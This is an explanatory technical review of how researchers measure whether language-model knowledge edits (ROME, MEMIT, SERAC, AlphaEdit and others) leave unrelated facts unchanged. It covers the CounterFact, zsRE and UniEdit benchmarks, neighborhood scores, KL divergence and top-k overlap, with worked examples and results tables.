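# Specificity of language model edits: which inputs must stay unchanged, and how leaks into other facts arise and are found

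## What it means for an edit to leave everything else unchanged

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It learns many facts during training, but some of what it learns is wrong or goes out of date, and retraining a whole model to correct one fact is rarely worth the cost. Since about 2020, researchers have worked on a cheaper alternative called knowledge editing or model editing. An edit is a deliberate change to a trained model, or to a memory attached to it, that alters the model's answer about one fact. It should leave every other answer unchanged. Specificity is how well an edit does this, and it is much harder to check than whether the one answer changed.

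Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, give an example that will serve throughout. They edited a small model, GPT-2-medium, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. The fact is false on purpose: no training text would have taught the model this, so the edit must be the cause. Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here "the Louvre / is located in / Paris", and an edit swaps the object:

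(the Louvre, is located in, Paris → Rome)

Paris is the old answer and Rome the new answer.

### Two families of editor

One family of methods changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method behind the Louvre example. ROME treats one weight matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table that takes a vector of activations, the key, and returns a vector carrying what the model has stored about the subject. It computes the key for "the Louvre", searches for an output vector that would make the model continue with "Rome", and adds a correction to the matrix so that the key returns that vector. MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads the correction over several layers and can install thousands of edits at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes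 a method of the same name that first removes from the correction whatever would change the matrix's output for a large sample of other keys. All three methods change weights that the model also uses for other facts.

The other family leaves the weights alone and stores its edits in a separate memory. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such system, SERAC, in which the user adds the question about the Louvre and its new answer to a list. For each input, a small classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies. If the highest probability is at least one half, a second, smaller model answers using that edit; otherwise the original model answers. The later systems GRACE and WISE also pair a memory with a gate, a component that decides for each input whether a stored edit applies. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing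 Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) describes another gated system, INLAY. When INLAY's gate finds no applicable edit, the output matches the unedited model's bit for bit.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that methods that edit a model's weights consistently damaged its core abilities, and that a simple retrieval baseline did better in every condition they tried. Singh got a similar result on RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks whether an edit carries over to the facts that follow from it while other facts about the same subject stay unchanged. On GPT-J, retrieval scored 0.40, INLAY 0.23 and AlphaEdit 0.14.

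### The requirement

Researchers usually require three things of an edit. First, the model must give the new answer, such as continuing "The Louvre is located in" with "Rome". This is called reliability or efficacy. Second, the model must give the same answer when the prompt is rephrased, for example as "Which city would I visit to see the Louvre?" This is usually called generality or generalization, and many researchers extend it to whatever follows from the edit, such as the Louvre being in Italy. Third, the edit must leave everything else unchanged.

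Mitchell and colleagues make "nothing else" precise by defining an edit's scope, the set of inputs whose answers ought to change because of the edit. All other inputs form the complement. For the Louvre edit, the complement includes "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a request for a sonnet and a page of Python code. It is less clear whether a list of museums to visit in Paris should now omit the Louvre, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous".

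Suppose for now that someone has settled the scope. Write *X* for all possible inputs, *S* for the scope, *p* for the unedited model's next-token probabilities and *p′* for the edited model's, or for those of model and memory together. The third requirement is then

$$p'(\cdot \mid x) = p(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X \setminus S$$

where the dot stands for every token in the vocabulary. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give nearly the same rule, with the model's output in place of its probabilities. The strict equality is still in use: *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines specificity as output on unrelated queries that "aligns identically with the unedited model".

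Requiring an edit to preserve the model's probabilities is stricter than requiring it to preserve only the top answer. Suppose the unedited model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and the edited model gives it 0.5. "Paris" is still the most likely answer, so a test that checks only the top answer would not detect the change. But a system that samples from the probabilities would now produce a different continuation half the time.

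The equation also uses the old model's output as the standard, whether or not that output was right. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Pierre Curie's field as medicine, then prompted it about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The unedited model had wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer. After a ROME edit, it still described him as an astronomer, which counts as a success. After an edit with MEND, a method that uses small trained networks to compute the weight change, it placed him in medicine. This is bleed-over, an unwanted change that an edit causes on an input in the complement. If the edited model had correctly called Millikan a physicist, that would also have violated the equation.

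### Where the requirement came from, and its two names

*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) gave an early statement of this requirement, outside language modeling. The paper aimed to correct single mistakes in image classifiers and translation systems, and required an editor to be reliable, local and efficient. Local meant that the editor should affect the network's other predictions as little as possible. In the first experiment, the researchers took an image classifier with a 6.3% error rate and made 1,000 independent edits, each forcing it to assign a random label to one test image. With plain gradient descent, a single edit shifted the error rate on the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points on average. A better update rule, confined to one part of the network, reduced the shift to 1.77 points, and training the network beforehand to withstand edits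 reduced it to 0.86.

*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) extended the problem to facts in language models. After an editor replaces some of the facts stored in a model, the model should contain the new facts and all the old ones that weren't replaced. Ordinary training on the new facts alone produced high accuracy on those facts, but accuracy on the rest fell almost to zero.

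De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) already stated the requirement in its present form in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They wanted new weights that change one prediction "while keeping all other predictions unchanged". They also wanted to preserve the model's scores, so that anyone who relies on its probability estimates need not recalibrate them. During training they limited the KL divergence between the old and new outputs, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative, reaching zero only when the two are identical.

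The terminology took longer to settle. De Cao and colleagues called the preservation of other facts "reliability", the word Sinitsin and colleagues had used for the edit taking effect. The MEND paper, *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), returned to "locality", and a year later Meng and colleagues used "specificity". Most authors now treat the last two terms as synonyms. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) refers to locality, "also known as specificity", and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) equates them in the reverse order.

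*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes specificity, which means that only the targeted fact changes, from locality, which means that the edit touches only a small subset of the weights. An edit can be local in this sense and still change the model's behavior on unrelated inputs. De Cao and colleagues had made this point against methods that merely keep the weight change small, arguing that a network is so nonlinear that a minimal change to its weights can completely alter its output on many inputs. "Specificity" is therefore the safer word for the requirement on behavior.

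### The size of the complement

The equation must hold for every *x*. GPT-2 models use a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible inputs of exactly ten tokens, and practically all of them lie in the complement of the Louvre edit. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact benchmark, which much later work uses. It has 21,919 records, each describing one edit, and tests each edit on about ten neighborhood prompts, which are questions about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. Testing a single edit on all 82,650 neighborhood prompts in the benchmark would still cover less than one in 10⁴² of the ten-token inputs.

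Nearly all of those ten-token sequences are gibberish that no one will ever type. But even if only one in 10³⁰ made sense, 10¹⁷ would remain, and real inputs are often much longer.

In their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues define locality as the expected rate of agreement between the edited and unedited models over all inputs outside the scope. They call it "difficult to compute in realistic scenarios" because the input space may be "excessively large or even infinite". Researchers therefore choose a set of test inputs in advance. Sinitsin and colleagues used a "control" set, De Cao and colleagues used a finite data set, and the MEND paper used inputs drawn at random. For SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues deliberately included some questions that resemble the edit. The expected rate is also an average that depends on how the inputs are weighted, which the equation does not specify. The choice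 of test inputs therefore sets the weighting, and a larger sample would not fix this.

The choice of test inputs can greatly change how specific an edit appears. Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL by fine-tuning one layer. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark that tests each edit on an unrelated fact, specificity fell only from 24.2 to 23.2. On CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, the same method lowered the score from 78.1 to 40.4.

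### The editor that does nothing

An editor that leaves the model as it is satisfies the equation on every input, whatever the scope, so we learn little about an editing method from its specificity alone. Zhu and colleagues saw this when they capped how far the weights could move. With a very low cap, the model kept the other facts but failed to learn the new ones, and a very high cap had the opposite effect. They averaged the accuracies on the two sets of facts, which helps, but under a plain average an editor that does nothing still scores about half if the model already knew the other facts.

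Meng and colleagues use the harmonic mean of three scores instead, and one low score is enough to drag that down. These are some of their results for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact:

| Editor | Edit takes | Holds under rephrasing | Neighborhood prompts | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
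| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The unedited model has the best neighborhood score of the four. It scores below 100 only because CounterFact checks whether the model prefers the true answer to the edit's new one, and GPT-2 XL sometimes preferred the new one even before the edit. MEND fails in the opposite way. An editor that made the model answer "Rome" to everything would fully meet the first two requirements, and MEND comes close to doing that.

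When Singh tested the editing method GRACE on 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, it scored 0.0 on edit accuracy because its stored keys rarely matched rephrased questions. Keys that rarely match will also rarely change the model's other answers, so GRACE would have looked excellent on specificity alone.

The same caution applies to editors that work. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, Fang and colleagues report a CounterFact specificity of 67.9 for AlphaEdit, against 89.5 for the unedited model. The drop seems more acceptable given that the share of successful edits rose from 7.9% to 98.9%.

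## How neighborhood prompts are built and scored

Meng and colleagues generated CounterFact's neighborhood prompts automatically from Wikidata, a public database of subject-relation-object facts, and ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts with several hand-written sentence templates for each relation.

### From one edit to ten prompts

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reprint a full record from the data set. Its edit changes the native language of the French film actress Danielle Darrieux:

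(Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French → English)

The original fact comes from ParaRel. Meng and colleagues drew the new answer from the objects that ParaRel pairs with the same relation, so a language replaces a language. To find neighbors, they kept the relation and the old answer, dropped the subject, and searched Wikidata for everyone else who fits:

(?, mother tongue, French)

The search returns people such as Montesquieu and Léon Blum. Each name goes into one of the relation's templates, which gives prompts like "The native language of Montesquieu is" and "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of". The record contains ten of these prompts. The right answer to all ten is French, and the edit should not change that.

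The neighbors share the answer that the edit removes, not the one it installs. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues confuse the two in their text, which says the search uses English, although their formula and the record both use French. CounterFact lists some native English speakers for this edit, such as J. R. R. Tolkien and George Orwell, under the name "attribute prompts", but they don't count toward the neighborhood score. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) prints another record with the same pattern. The edit changes Leonardo Balada's workplace from Pittsburgh to Paris. The neighborhood prompt is about Carlo Rovelli, who worked in Pittsburgh, and the attribute prompt is about Salvador Dalí, who worked in Paris.

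Meng and colleagues preferred this search to random sampling because they expected such subjects to lie close to the edited one in the model's internal representation, so a linear change to the weights should be more likely to affect them. But the search guarantees only that the subjects share an answer with the edited one. Darrieux's ten prompts cover eight people (François Bayrou appears three times), five of whom were prime ministers of France. For an edit that moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, the neighbors include a bank, a football club and an intelligence agency.

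The prompts also repeat across records, and each is used for two or three edits on average. Going by the published counts per relation, they cover only about 34 relations.

### Neighborhood Score and Neighborhood Magnitude

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the neighborhood prompts and $p'$ the edited model's probabilities, as before. The Neighborhood Score is the share of prompts on which the old answer is more probable than the new one:

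$$\text{NS} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : p'(o_{\text{old}} \mid x_i) > p'(o_{\text{new}} \mid x_i)\,\}$$

The Neighborhood Magnitude is the average difference between the two probabilities:

$$\text{NM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,p'(o_{\text{old}} \mid x_i) - p'(o_{\text{new}} \mid x_i)\,\bigr]$$

Here is an invented example. Suppose that before the Darrieux edit, the model gave French 0.65 and English 0.05 on each of three prompts. NS was then 100% and NM was 0.60. After the edit the probabilities are these:

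| Prompt about | French | English | Difference | French ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montesquieu | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | yes |
| Léon Blum | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | yes |
| Raymond Barre | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | no |

NS is now 2/3, or about 67%, and NM is (0.55 + 0.05 − 0.30)/3 = 0.10. Blum's prompt counts as a full success in NS, although French has lost nearly all of its lead. NM reflects that loss, but it is an average, so Montesquieu's large lead more than offsets the prompt on which the model now gives the wrong language.

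Editors that score similarly on one measure can differ on the other. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer gave an NS of 40.4 and an NM of −6.2 percentage points, while MEND, before any training on CounterFact, gave 37.9 and −11.6. MEND therefore pushed the neighbors considerably further toward the new answer. After training on CounterFact, its NM fell to −69.9.

Neither formula includes the unedited model's probabilities, so a score means little unless it is compared with the unedited model's score. The unedited GPT-2 XL had an NM of 5.0 points, which means the old answer was on average only slightly more probable than a false one before any edit.

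### What these prompts detect and what they miss

The design is good at catching one kind of failure, where the new answer spreads to other subjects that share the edited relation. Fine-tuning GPT-J is the clearest case. Every edit succeeded, but NS fell from 83.0 to 10.3. In effect, the model had learned to give the new answer to that kind of question regardless of the subject.

The score also misses damage to other facts about the edited subject, such as Darrieux's birthplace or occupation, because every neighborhood prompt has a different subject. Meng and colleagues found this kind of damage only by reading generated text. After a constrained form of fine-tuning placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote about the island as if it were a university campus. After ROME made Microsoft the developer of Sonic Drift 2, the model described the video game as a standard for Microsoft Office.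 The researchers call this "essence drift" and say it is hard to detect quantitatively.

Even within the edited relation, the prompts cover only subjects that share the old answer. If the Darrieux edit also made the model give English as the native language of German speakers, her ten prompts would not reveal it.

The comparison can also miss a change to a third answer. If the edited model gives "Italian" a probability of 0.90, "French" 0.05 and "English" 0.01 on the Montesquieu prompt, the prompt still counts as a success because "French" is more probable than "English". Liu and colleagues call this kind of comparison overly permissive for that reason.

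Both scores also measure only the answer that directly follows a short prompt. CounterFact has prompts for generating longer text, and a measure of how repetitive that text is, but those prompts are all about the edited subject. An edit could leave the answer to "The native language of Montesquieu is" unchanged and still degrade a paragraph the model writes about Montesquieu. The standard prompts also don't mention the edited subject before the question about the neighbor, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+ to add prompts that do.

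### Unrelated trivia

In the older zsRE, each record contains a question to edit, a rephrased version and one unrelated question. Meng and colleagues print a record in which the edit changes the year the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned, and the unrelated question is "When did the wave hill walk off end". In the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues drew the unrelated questions from the same pool as the edits. Other researchers take them from Natural Questions, a separate question-answering data set.

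These questions rarely reveal any damage. The tiny drop after fine-tuning was typical, as all seven editors that Meng and colleagues tested on GPT-2 XL stayed within one point of the unedited model's score of 24.2. They explain that the zsRE questions are drawn from a very large space of facts, while edits are most likely to bleed over into facts about related subjects. The low starting score also makes damage harder to detect, since a model that gets most of the questions wrong has few right answers to lose.

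Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, compared the two practices with a stricter score, the share of predictions that stay the same as the unedited model's. On GPT-J, nine of ten editors scored lower on CounterFact's neighbors than on zsRE's trivia. The exception, De Cao and colleagues' KE, installed almost no edits. T-Patcher, which adds a few trained neurons to the model's last layer, had the widest gap, scoring 96.2 on the trivia and 8.4 on the neighbors.

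The pattern is less regular on T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model that Yao and colleagues fine-tuned on Natural Questions before editing. Three of the eight editors did worse on the trivia than on the neighbors. So neighbors are usually the harder test, but a good score on them does not guarantee a good score on more distant inputs.

### Other relations, distracting context and other tasks

Yao and colleagues also added three tests that address some of the gaps in CounterFact. The first asks about other relations of the edited subject. The second puts the edited fact in front of an otherwise unrelated prompt, following Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. The third leaves factual recall altogether and checks whether the edited model can still do commonsense reasoning. These are their specificity scores for GPT-J, with the two older tests alongside:

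| Editor | zsRE trivia | CounterFact neighbors | Other relations | Distracting context | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 37.2 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 93.8 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 93.6 | 78.9 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 99.6 | 97.2 | 86.8 | 60.5 | 74.6 |
| T-Patcher | 96.2 | 8.4 | 91.5 | 17.6 | 75.0 |
| SERAC | 99.9 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
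| IKE | 59.2 | 35.6 | 84.1 | 66.0 | 75.3 |

IKE changes no weights at all. It puts the edited fact and some worked examples into the prompt.

Yao and colleagues conclude that current methods "excel" at leaving other relations alone. That seems generous to ROME and MEND, which score 78.9 and 73.5 on that test, compared with about 94 on the CounterFact neighbors. The two tests use different questions, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide, but it fits the essence drift that Meng and colleagues saw in generated text. T-Patcher shows the opposite pattern, failing almost completely on the neighbors but doing well on the subject's other relations. ROME therefore looks better than T-Patcher on the neighbors but worse on the other relations.

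The last column is perhaps the most worrying for weight editing. SERAC and IKE leave the original weights unchanged and score about 75, which roughly indicates what an undamaged model can do. ROME, MEND and fine-tuning score around 50, and Yao and colleagues ran these tests mainly after a single edit. MEMIT also changes weights but scores about as well as SERAC and IKE.

### Unchanged questions from a knowledge graph

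CounterFact searches Wikidata only for facts that share the edit's relation and old answer. Newer benchmarks draw on the database more widely. The largest of these is *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), which cuts Wikidata's 113.7 million entities to 29.9 million and samples edits from 25 fields ranging from astronomy to law. Each of its 311,142 entries has one edit, one question whose answer should follow from the edit, and one whose answer should stay the same. The questions whose answers should stay the same involve 1,784 relations, compared with about 34 in CounterFact.

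To make such a question, a program picks one of four starting points at random: the edit's subject, its relation, its object, or an entity with no connection to the edit. It finds another fact that contains the starting point, and may extend this into a chain of up to four linked facts, always leaving out the edited fact itself. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then turns the chain into a sentence with a blank at the end. Depending on the overlap with the edit, the outcome can look like this:

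| Shared with the edit | What the edit installs | What must stay unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The posthumous name of Dou Rong, a Han-dynasty minister | The name of Dou Rong's sibling |
| Relation | The person to whom a poetry collection is dedicated | The deity to whom a Japanese shrine is dedicated |
| Object | An 1891 earthquake as the cause of a fault | The coordinates of that earthquake |
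| Relation and one entity | One discoverer of a type of cell | Another discoverer of the same type |

The last row covers relations that allow several right answers, where adding one answer must not erase another. RippleEdits also tests for this. In the row for relations, UniEdit's question may be about any subject that has the relation, whatever its answer, while CounterFact's neighbors all share the old answer.

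On Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model than those in the earlier studies, Chen and colleagues report these specificity scores, with the unedited model at 100:

| Editor | Specificity on UniEdit |
|---|---|
| GRACE | 99.97 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.7 |
| ROME | 95.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 84.3 |
| T-Patcher | 83.3 |
| IKE | 80.8 |

The order is quite different from the one on CounterFact. SERAC, which came first on the neighbors in Yao and colleagues' comparison, is near the bottom. Chen and colleagues say SERAC and IKE score low because both have learned from examples how edits should spread and apply this too freely, though it also makes them good at carrying an edit over to related questions. GRACE comes first because, as in Singh's test, its edits rarely apply beyond their exact wording.

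The most surprising score is for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues got 91.3 on GPT-J, while Meng and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same layer at the same learning rate, got a Neighborhood Score of 10.3. There are several possible reasons, and the published results don't separate them. UniEdit installs true facts, while CounterFact installs false ones. Many of UniEdit's questions have little in common with the edit, since one starting point in four is a random entity. UniEdit also passes an answer if its tokens are among the model's five most probable, so an answer could drop from first place to fifth and still pass. I would guess that the choice of questions matters a good deal, because in UniEdit's own breakdown, questions that shared both a relation and an object with the edit were harder than those that shared only the object. Longer chains of facts did not make the questions harder, and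 sometimes made them easier. This is what Meng and colleagues' reasoning would predict, and it means that the questions most likely to reveal damage can be a small share of a large random sample from a knowledge graph.

Some benchmarks draw on other sources for questions whose answers an edit should leave unchanged. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) covers edits that insert whole passages of text, for which a single fact triple is a poor comparison. For each edit in two existing benchmarks (1,000 and 975 edits), it adds a Wikipedia document on a related topic that shares no facts with the edit, along with random documents and ordinary fact triples.

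In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), a language model writes three questions for each edit, about the same entity or place as the edit. If the edit concerns the British head of state, the questions might be about Britain's geography or currency. The instructions limit the questions to common knowledge that the unedited model probably has, which avoids the zsRE problem of questions that the unedited model already gets wrong. They also exclude questions about changes of political office, because another edit in the same batch may be meant to change those answers.

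*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still tests specificity on the two older data sets, zsRE and CounterFact. It counts any change from the unedited model's answer as a failure, whereas the Neighborhood Score requires only that the old answer remain more probable than the new one.

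## Measuring change with KL divergence and other whole-distribution scores

The tests described so far check one answer per prompt or compare two answers, but the requirement covers the probability of every token in the vocabulary. A more direct test is to run the same prompt through the unedited and edited models and measure how much their next-token probabilities differ.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a test of this kind to CounterFact in 2023. They had noticed that after the Louvre edit, mentioning the museum made the model more likely to output related words such as "Vatican" as well as "Rome". The Neighborhood Score can't detect this. Their score is the KL divergence between the original and edited models, averaged over the neighborhood prompts.

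### The formula and two worked cases

For a prompt *x*, with *p* for the unedited model and *p′* for the edited one, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(w \mid x)}{p'(w \mid x)}$$

where *w* runs over the vocabulary. Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its old and new probability, weighted by the old probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The sum has no upper limit.

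Here are two invented outcomes for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in" after the Louvre edit:

| | Paris | Rome | All other tokens | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Rome gains | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Other tokens gain | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

If Rome gains, the sum is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.35) + 0, or 0.365 − 0.097, which is about 0.27 nats. If the other tokens gain, it is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.50) + 0 + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.45), or 0.529 − 0.110, which is about 0.42 nats. The edited model therefore gives tokens drawn from the unedited model a lower probability than the unedited model does, by a geometric average factor of about 1.3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

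"Paris" stays ahead of "Rome" in both cases, so both pass the Neighborhood Score. The Neighborhood Magnitude averages the gap between the two answers' probabilities, which shrinks from 0.85 to 0.25 if "Rome" gains but only to 0.45 if the other tokens do. The shift toward "Rome" is therefore worse by Neighborhood Magnitude but milder by KL divergence. The orderings differ because the gap measures movement toward the edit's new answer, while KL measures movement in any direction, so we can't tell from a KL value alone whether "Rome" leaked.

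The table treats tens of thousands of tokens as a single entry, which is accurate only if they keep their relative proportions. Any change in those proportions would raise the divergence. The formula is also asymmetric, so swapping the two models would give 0.44 and 0.69 instead.

The new KL divergence score can reveal differences between editing methods that the Neighborhood Score misses. When Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested single edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, ROME and MEMIT had similar Neighborhood Scores (76% and 77%), but ROME's KL divergence was about five times MEMIT's (1.5 × 10⁻⁶ against 2.9 × 10⁻⁷).

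Those values are oddly small for a sum over the whole vocabulary. The code may have averaged over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens instead of summing, since multiplying by 50,257 gives more normal values, about 0.075 for ROME and 0.015 for MEMIT. That is only a conjecture, but it's safer to compare these numbers with each other than with those of later studies.

### Top-k overlap

A KL value is hard to interpret on its own, so Liu and colleagues pair it with a percentage. They take the *k* tokens that each model considers most probable and compute the share that the two lists have in common:

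$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}$$

Suppose the unedited model's five most probable next tokens are "Paris", "the", "France", "central" and "Europe", and the edited model's are "Paris", "Rome", "the", "Italy" and "France". The lists share three tokens, so the top-5 overlap is 60%. With *k* = 1, the score for a set of prompts is the percentage of prompts for which the most probable token stayed the same.

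The overlap ignores the order of the tokens and their probabilities. If "Paris" and "Rome" were both among the top five before the edit and then swapped places, the top-5 overlap could still be 100%, even though the edit had leaked completely. Top-1 overlap would catch the swap, but it would miss both cases in the table above. A large *k* makes the score sensitive to tokens the model would hardly ever produce. When one token has a probability of 0.90, the tokens in ninth and tenth place have very little, but the score still falls if they drop off the list. Liu and colleagues report overlaps for *k* = 1, 5 and 10 alongside KL, which is a sensible way to deal with these problems.

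### The case against a fixed answer

In their January 2026 study, they mainly argue against judging specificity by an answer that the data set fixes in advance. They examine three scores that do this. The exact-answer score requires the model to generate the data set's answer word for word. The token score counts how often the model's top choice is the next correct token when the model is fed the correct answer one token at a time. The old-versus-new comparison works like the Neighborhood Score.

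They raise three objections. One is that the model may not have given the data set's answer even before the edit. It may not have learned the fact, or it may write "MIT" where the data set has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The score then counts a failure that the edit didn't cause.

Fluency can also distort token scores. After "Massachusetts", a model will probably continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. A long answer can therefore get a good token score even if the model doesn't know the fact, and the more fluent phrase has an advantage when the old and new answers are compared.

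Their remaining objection is that a yes-or-no result for each prompt is very poorly suited to a quantity that varies continuously. Nearly every editor scores low on exact matching because it is so strict, and high on the comparison because it is so lenient.

To see how often these problems occur, they took 2,000 specificity questions each from zsRE and from a version of CounterFact, and had an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer them. A second language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each response agreed with the data set. They then scored the two groups separately:

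| Data set and group | Share of questions | Exact answer | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model agrees | 33% | 0.5 | 40.6 (tokens) |
| zsRE, model disagrees | 67% | 0.0 | 37.6 (tokens) |
| CounterFact, model agrees | 51% | 35.7 | 97.6 (comparison) |
| CounterFact, model disagrees | 49% | 0.0 | 81.2 (comparison) |

On two thirds of the zsRE questions, Llama's answer didn't agree with the data set's, so an edit had no correct answer to damage. When the answers did agree, Llama almost never used the data set's exact words. The most serious problem is that its token scores were nearly as high on questions it got wrong as on questions it got right.

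The CounterFact figures are weaker evidence of a fluency problem. A model that gives a wrong or vague answer about Montesquieu's native language might still have learned enough to assign French a higher probability than English, so the 81.2 figure could partly reflect incomplete knowledge.

Comparing the edited model's score with the unedited model's doesn't fully solve this. Questions that the unedited model gets wrong can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, and any gains on them can offset losses on other questions.

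### Varying MEMIT's preservation weight

A good specificity score should get worse when an editor does less to protect other facts. Liu and colleagues tested this with MEMIT, which chooses its weight change by balancing fitting the new facts against preserving the matrix's outputs for a large sample of other keys. A multiplier, λ, sets how much preserving those outputs counts. Its usual value is 15,000, and they varied it from 150 to 1.5 million.

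At each setting they installed 2,000 edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch. They avoided a sequence of edits because each edit shifts the keys that later ones should protect, which would blur the effect of λ. They also checked that λ did its job, and the average disturbance to the protected keys did shrink steadily as λ rose. These are the results on CounterFact:

| λ | Exact answer | Old beats new | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
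|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| 15,000 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

From the strongest protection to the weakest, the old-versus-new comparison fell by only 2.6 points, while KL divergence rose about 37-fold and top-1 overlap fell by 21 points. The exact-answer score was higher after every edit than before editing.

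On zsRE, at the usual λ, the token score on questions unrelated to the edits rose from 38.5 to 43.4, although the edits didn't supply the answers. Yet the model's most probable first token changed on 56% of those questions. The 2,000 short answers in the edits probably made the model answer other questions more briefly too, which brought its wording closer to the data set's. A researcher who looked only at the token score would have concluded that the edits did no harm.

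Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the case against the older scores. They measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when one reverses the other. The exact-answer score on CounterFact has a τ of only 0.20 with the disturbance to the protected keys. The old-versus-new comparison has a τ of 0.87, so it mostly ranks the settings correctly, although its value changes very little between them.

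How much the comparison moves also depends on the model. Between the unedited model and the weakest protection, it fell from 85.8 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a clear drop, and from 77.8 to 68.4 on GPT-2 XL. KL was also imperfect. For Qwen on zsRE, it fell slightly, from 5.02 to 4.76, when λ was reduced from 1,500 to 150, while the top-k overlaps kept falling as expected.

Using λ as the reference is also somewhat circular. λ limits changes to a sample of stored keys, not to the model's answers on the test questions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not uniquely determine final specificity". They consider it reasonably correlated with specificity in practice, which seems fair for a comparison within one editor, where little else changes.

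### Ten editors compared

Liu and colleagues then scored ten editors, again with 2,000 edits each. PRUNE and NAMET, which build on the same approach as MEMIT, scored within two points of it on top-1 overlap. These are the other eight on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Editor | CounterFact: edits that take | CounterFact: old beats new | CounterFact: KL | CounterFact: top-1 | zsRE: token score | zsRE: KL | zsRE: top-1 |
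|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.6 | 0 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 0.09 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 1.75 | 53.1 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 87.9 | 0.42 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 0.58 | 46.6 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.0 |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 87.3 | 0.54 | 74.4 | 42.7 | 0.69 | 42.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 0.92 | 32.6 |
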